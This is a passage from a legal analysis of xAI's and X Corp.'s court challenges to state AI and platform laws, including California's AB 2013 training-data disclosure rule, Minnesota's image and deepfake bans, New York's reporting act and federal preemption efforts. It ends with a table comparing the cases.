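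Judge Frank relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay after the governor signed the bill. He also found no irreparable harm and didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech. The Eighth Circuit then halted enforcement in a single sentence without giving reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cites CBS Minnesota.

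The order gives the Ninth Circuit little guidance. California can point out that xAI waited 15 months to challenge AB 2013, and xAI can answer that a three-month delay didn't stop the Eighth Circuit. But the order gave no reasons, so nobody knows what the judges thought of the delay. It also concerned a ban on making images, whereas AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary.

It isn't clear whether the order protects companies other than xAI. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) says that the court put the law on hold, but the docket summary shows that xAI had asked the trial judge to bar enforcement only against itself, so other companies may still face enforcement.

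### Laws on election deepfakes

In 2024, California passed two laws on deceptive election content. AB 2839 limited when people could knowingly distribute it, and AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label it around elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, sued first. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and X Corp. sued later.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck down both AB 2839 and AB 2655 in August 2025. He held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. The dispute has since reached the Ninth Circuit as *Babylon Bee v. Bonta*.

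Part of that case concerns compelled speech. AB 2839 let people publish satire if they labelled it as manipulated, but the judge noted that the required label was so large it would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video. That requirement is much like the billboard notice in *NIFLA*. An AB 2013 summary is very different because it sits on its own web page, so California could lose the deepfake appeal without weakening its defence of AB 2013.

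Section 230 also gives developers little help against AB 2013, because it protects companies from liability for other people's content, and a training-data summary is the developer's own statement about its product.

In April 2025 X Corp. sued Minnesota over a separate law that makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes before an election. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment, conflicts with Section 230 and is too vague. Kohls and a state legislator had already challenged the same law, and in January 2025 a federal judge refused them an injunction, partly because the legislator had waited more than a year to sue. Delay also hurt xAI in its own Minnesota case, although the Eighth Circuit has given the company temporary relief.

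### NetChoice and automated feeds

NetChoice's best-known suits are about social media and children's privacy, but some of them matter for AI because they involve the question of when an automated system expresses its owner's views.

In *Moody*, the Supreme Court treated a platform's curated feed as expression when the platform applied its own content rules. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the feed would still be expression if a company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let the tool decide what counted, since the humans with free-speech rights might not have made an expressive choice about any particular post.

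In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit let California enforce most of SB 976, which restricts personalised feeds for children. The court reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, so NetChoice, the trade group challenging the law, couldn't argue the point for all its members at once.

A court could weaken xAI's broader theory by examining how Grok works before deciding whether choosing its training data was expression. xAI would then need evidence about its actual choices. It might have some, since it advertises Grok as less deferential than other chatbots. A developer that collected most of the public web and removed duplicates would have a harder time showing that its choices were expressive.

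### The New York reporting law

The most useful of these rulings for California came from New York in August 2026, when X Corp. lost a challenge to the state's Stop Hiding Hate Act. The act requires social media companies to disclose how they moderate hate speech, extremism, harassment, disinformation and foreign political interference. It is much like the law X Corp. had defeated in the Ninth Circuit two years earlier.

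Stempel (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X* that Judge John Cronan considered the required reports "purely factual and uncontroversial information" and reasonably related to New York's interest in letting people make informed choices about social media. He also observed that businesses "always exercise their discretion, judgment, and opinions", so the law wasn't invalid merely because the reports involved judgement.

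This reasoning is hard to reconcile with *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which still binds the panel deciding xAI's appeal. But California's argument doesn't depend on Cronan being right about contested content. If a company's account of how it handles hate speech can be factual, the number of data points in a training set surely can be too.

The decision also gives New York some help defending its frontier-model law, although a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, even in the same district.

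### Who has not sued over AB 2013

xAI is the only developer known to have challenged AB 2013 in court. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries instead. Trade associations have stayed out too, though they led the challenges to Oregon's drug-pricing law and California's climate laws.

Other large developers' silence in court is weak evidence that AB 2013 is constitutional. A rival can let xAI pay for the case and rely on a favourable precedent later, and a company facing copyright suits may not want to argue in public about where it got its data. Their silence is better evidence that the law's burden is small, because at least one of them would probably have objected in court if a 300-word summary threatened secrets worth billions.

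### The Justice Department's task force

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. In it he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones by 11 March 2026. The order also threatens some states' remaining federal broadband money.

*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026) notes that the order named only Colorado's law. But the order also required the Commerce Department's list to include laws that may compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, a description that closely fits AB 2013.

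The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force by memo on 9 January. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, it can sue on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful.

So far the Justice Department's known filings against state AI laws have supported lawsuits that xAI started. The department became a party in the Colorado case. In Minnesota it filed only a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view without making the government a party, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) explains. The department didn't immediately respond when Axios asked whether the Colorado filing was part of the work under the executive order.

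The federal government is not known to have filed anything in support of xAI in the AB 2013 appeal. The Justice Department may have other priorities, or it may see a risk in xAI's theory because the federal government itself requires many disclosures. Both explanations are guesses.

The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force can't cancel a state law; the department has to take the state to court and win. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the task force with statutes such as the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress itself limited state power. The administration has also returned to an old target. A July 2026 federal proposal against ideology in state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

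### Whether Congress will override state laws

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. A federal agency can also preempt state law, but only with power that Congress has given it. In his order, Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state ones. The commission regulates phones and broadcasting, and it is doubtful that Congress has given it the power to set such a standard.

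In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Later attempts also failed, and as of late October 2026 Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that states had meanwhile turned to narrower bills.

Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a more limited federal proposal from that month, a bipartisan draft by two House members. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

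That wording may or may not cover AB 2013. xAI would say that a law about training data plainly targets development. California could answer that developers can still train on any data they like and only have to describe it afterwards. If Congress wants to remove laws like AB 2013, it would do better to mention disclosure explicitly.

A free-speech ruling and a preemption statute would have different effects on AB 2013:

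- If California wins on speech, Congress can still override AB 2013 the next day.
- If xAI wins on speech, Congress can't rescue the law, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states.
- If Congress overrides AB 2013 before the Ninth Circuit rules, the judges might dismiss the appeal as moot and leave the free-speech question open.

The second of these is awkward for anyone who wants one federal standard to replace the many state ones. The House draft would also require developers to publish information about risk, and a broad win for xAI would give a company grounds to refuse.

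### A campaign, or several separate rights?

xAI sued three states in seven months and told the Supreme Court in the Oregon drug-pricing case that compelled disclosures deserve stricter review. Its lawsuits could be seen as a campaign against AI regulation. The California and Colorado suits rely on a similar idea, that choosing what goes into a model is a form of expression. A court that accepted this idea would cast doubt on many rules about how companies build AI systems.

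xAI can fairly reply that each suit defends a different right. AB 2013 makes it speak, Colorado's act would have made it change its model, and Minnesota's law punishes it for what users do with a tool. Winning one case wouldn't decide the others. The company also had little choice about suing state by state, since each attorney general enforces a different law. And it hasn't attacked everything: it isn't known to have sued over SB 53, although that law is more exposed on free speech than AB 2013.

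xAI's own litigation can reasonably be called a campaign, as long as the word doesn't imply that the company opposes every rule or that the industry is behind the effort. Kohls and The Babylon Bee are defending satire, and Minnesota's strict liability would trouble many free-speech lawyers no matter who had sued. The legal merits have to be judged separately for each law.

### The cases compared

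| Case | Rule | Main grounds | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xAI v. Bonta* | Training-data summaries, California | Speech, takings, vagueness | Injunction refused; Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 |
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* | Reports on content moderation, California | Speech | X Corp. won in the Ninth Circuit in 2024; settled in 2025 |
| *X Corp. v. James* | Reports on content moderation, New York | Speech | Dismissed on 26 August 2026 |
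| *xAI v. Weiser* | Algorithmic discrimination, Colorado | Speech, commerce, vagueness, equal protection | State replaced the law; suit continuing in October 2026 |
| *xAI v. Ellison* | Fake nude images, Minnesota | Speech | Enforcement halted on 2 October 2026 during the appeal |
| *X Corp. v. Ellison* | Election deepfakes, Minnesota | Speech, Section 230, vagueness | Filed in April 2025 |
| *Babylon Bee v. Bonta* and related suits | Election deepfakes, California | Speech, Section 230 | Both laws struck down in August 2025; in the Ninth Circuit |
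| *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Personalised feeds for children, California | Speech | Ninth Circuit let most of the law stand in September 2025 |

Challengers have done better against laws that control content than against laws that require disclosure. They defeated California's election deepfake laws in the trial court and halted Minnesota's image ban. Judges have so far refused to block AB 2013, and they dismissed the challenge to New York's reporting law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a challenger succeeded against a disclosure law, but that law required reports on the most contested categories of speech.

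The pattern is only suggestive, because there are few cases and several results had little to do with the merits. Colorado's legislature acted before the judge did, and the Eighth Circuit gave no reasons. Results can also depend heavily on the court. X Corp. challenged two reporting laws with very similar requirements, winning in the Ninth Circuit and losing in New York.
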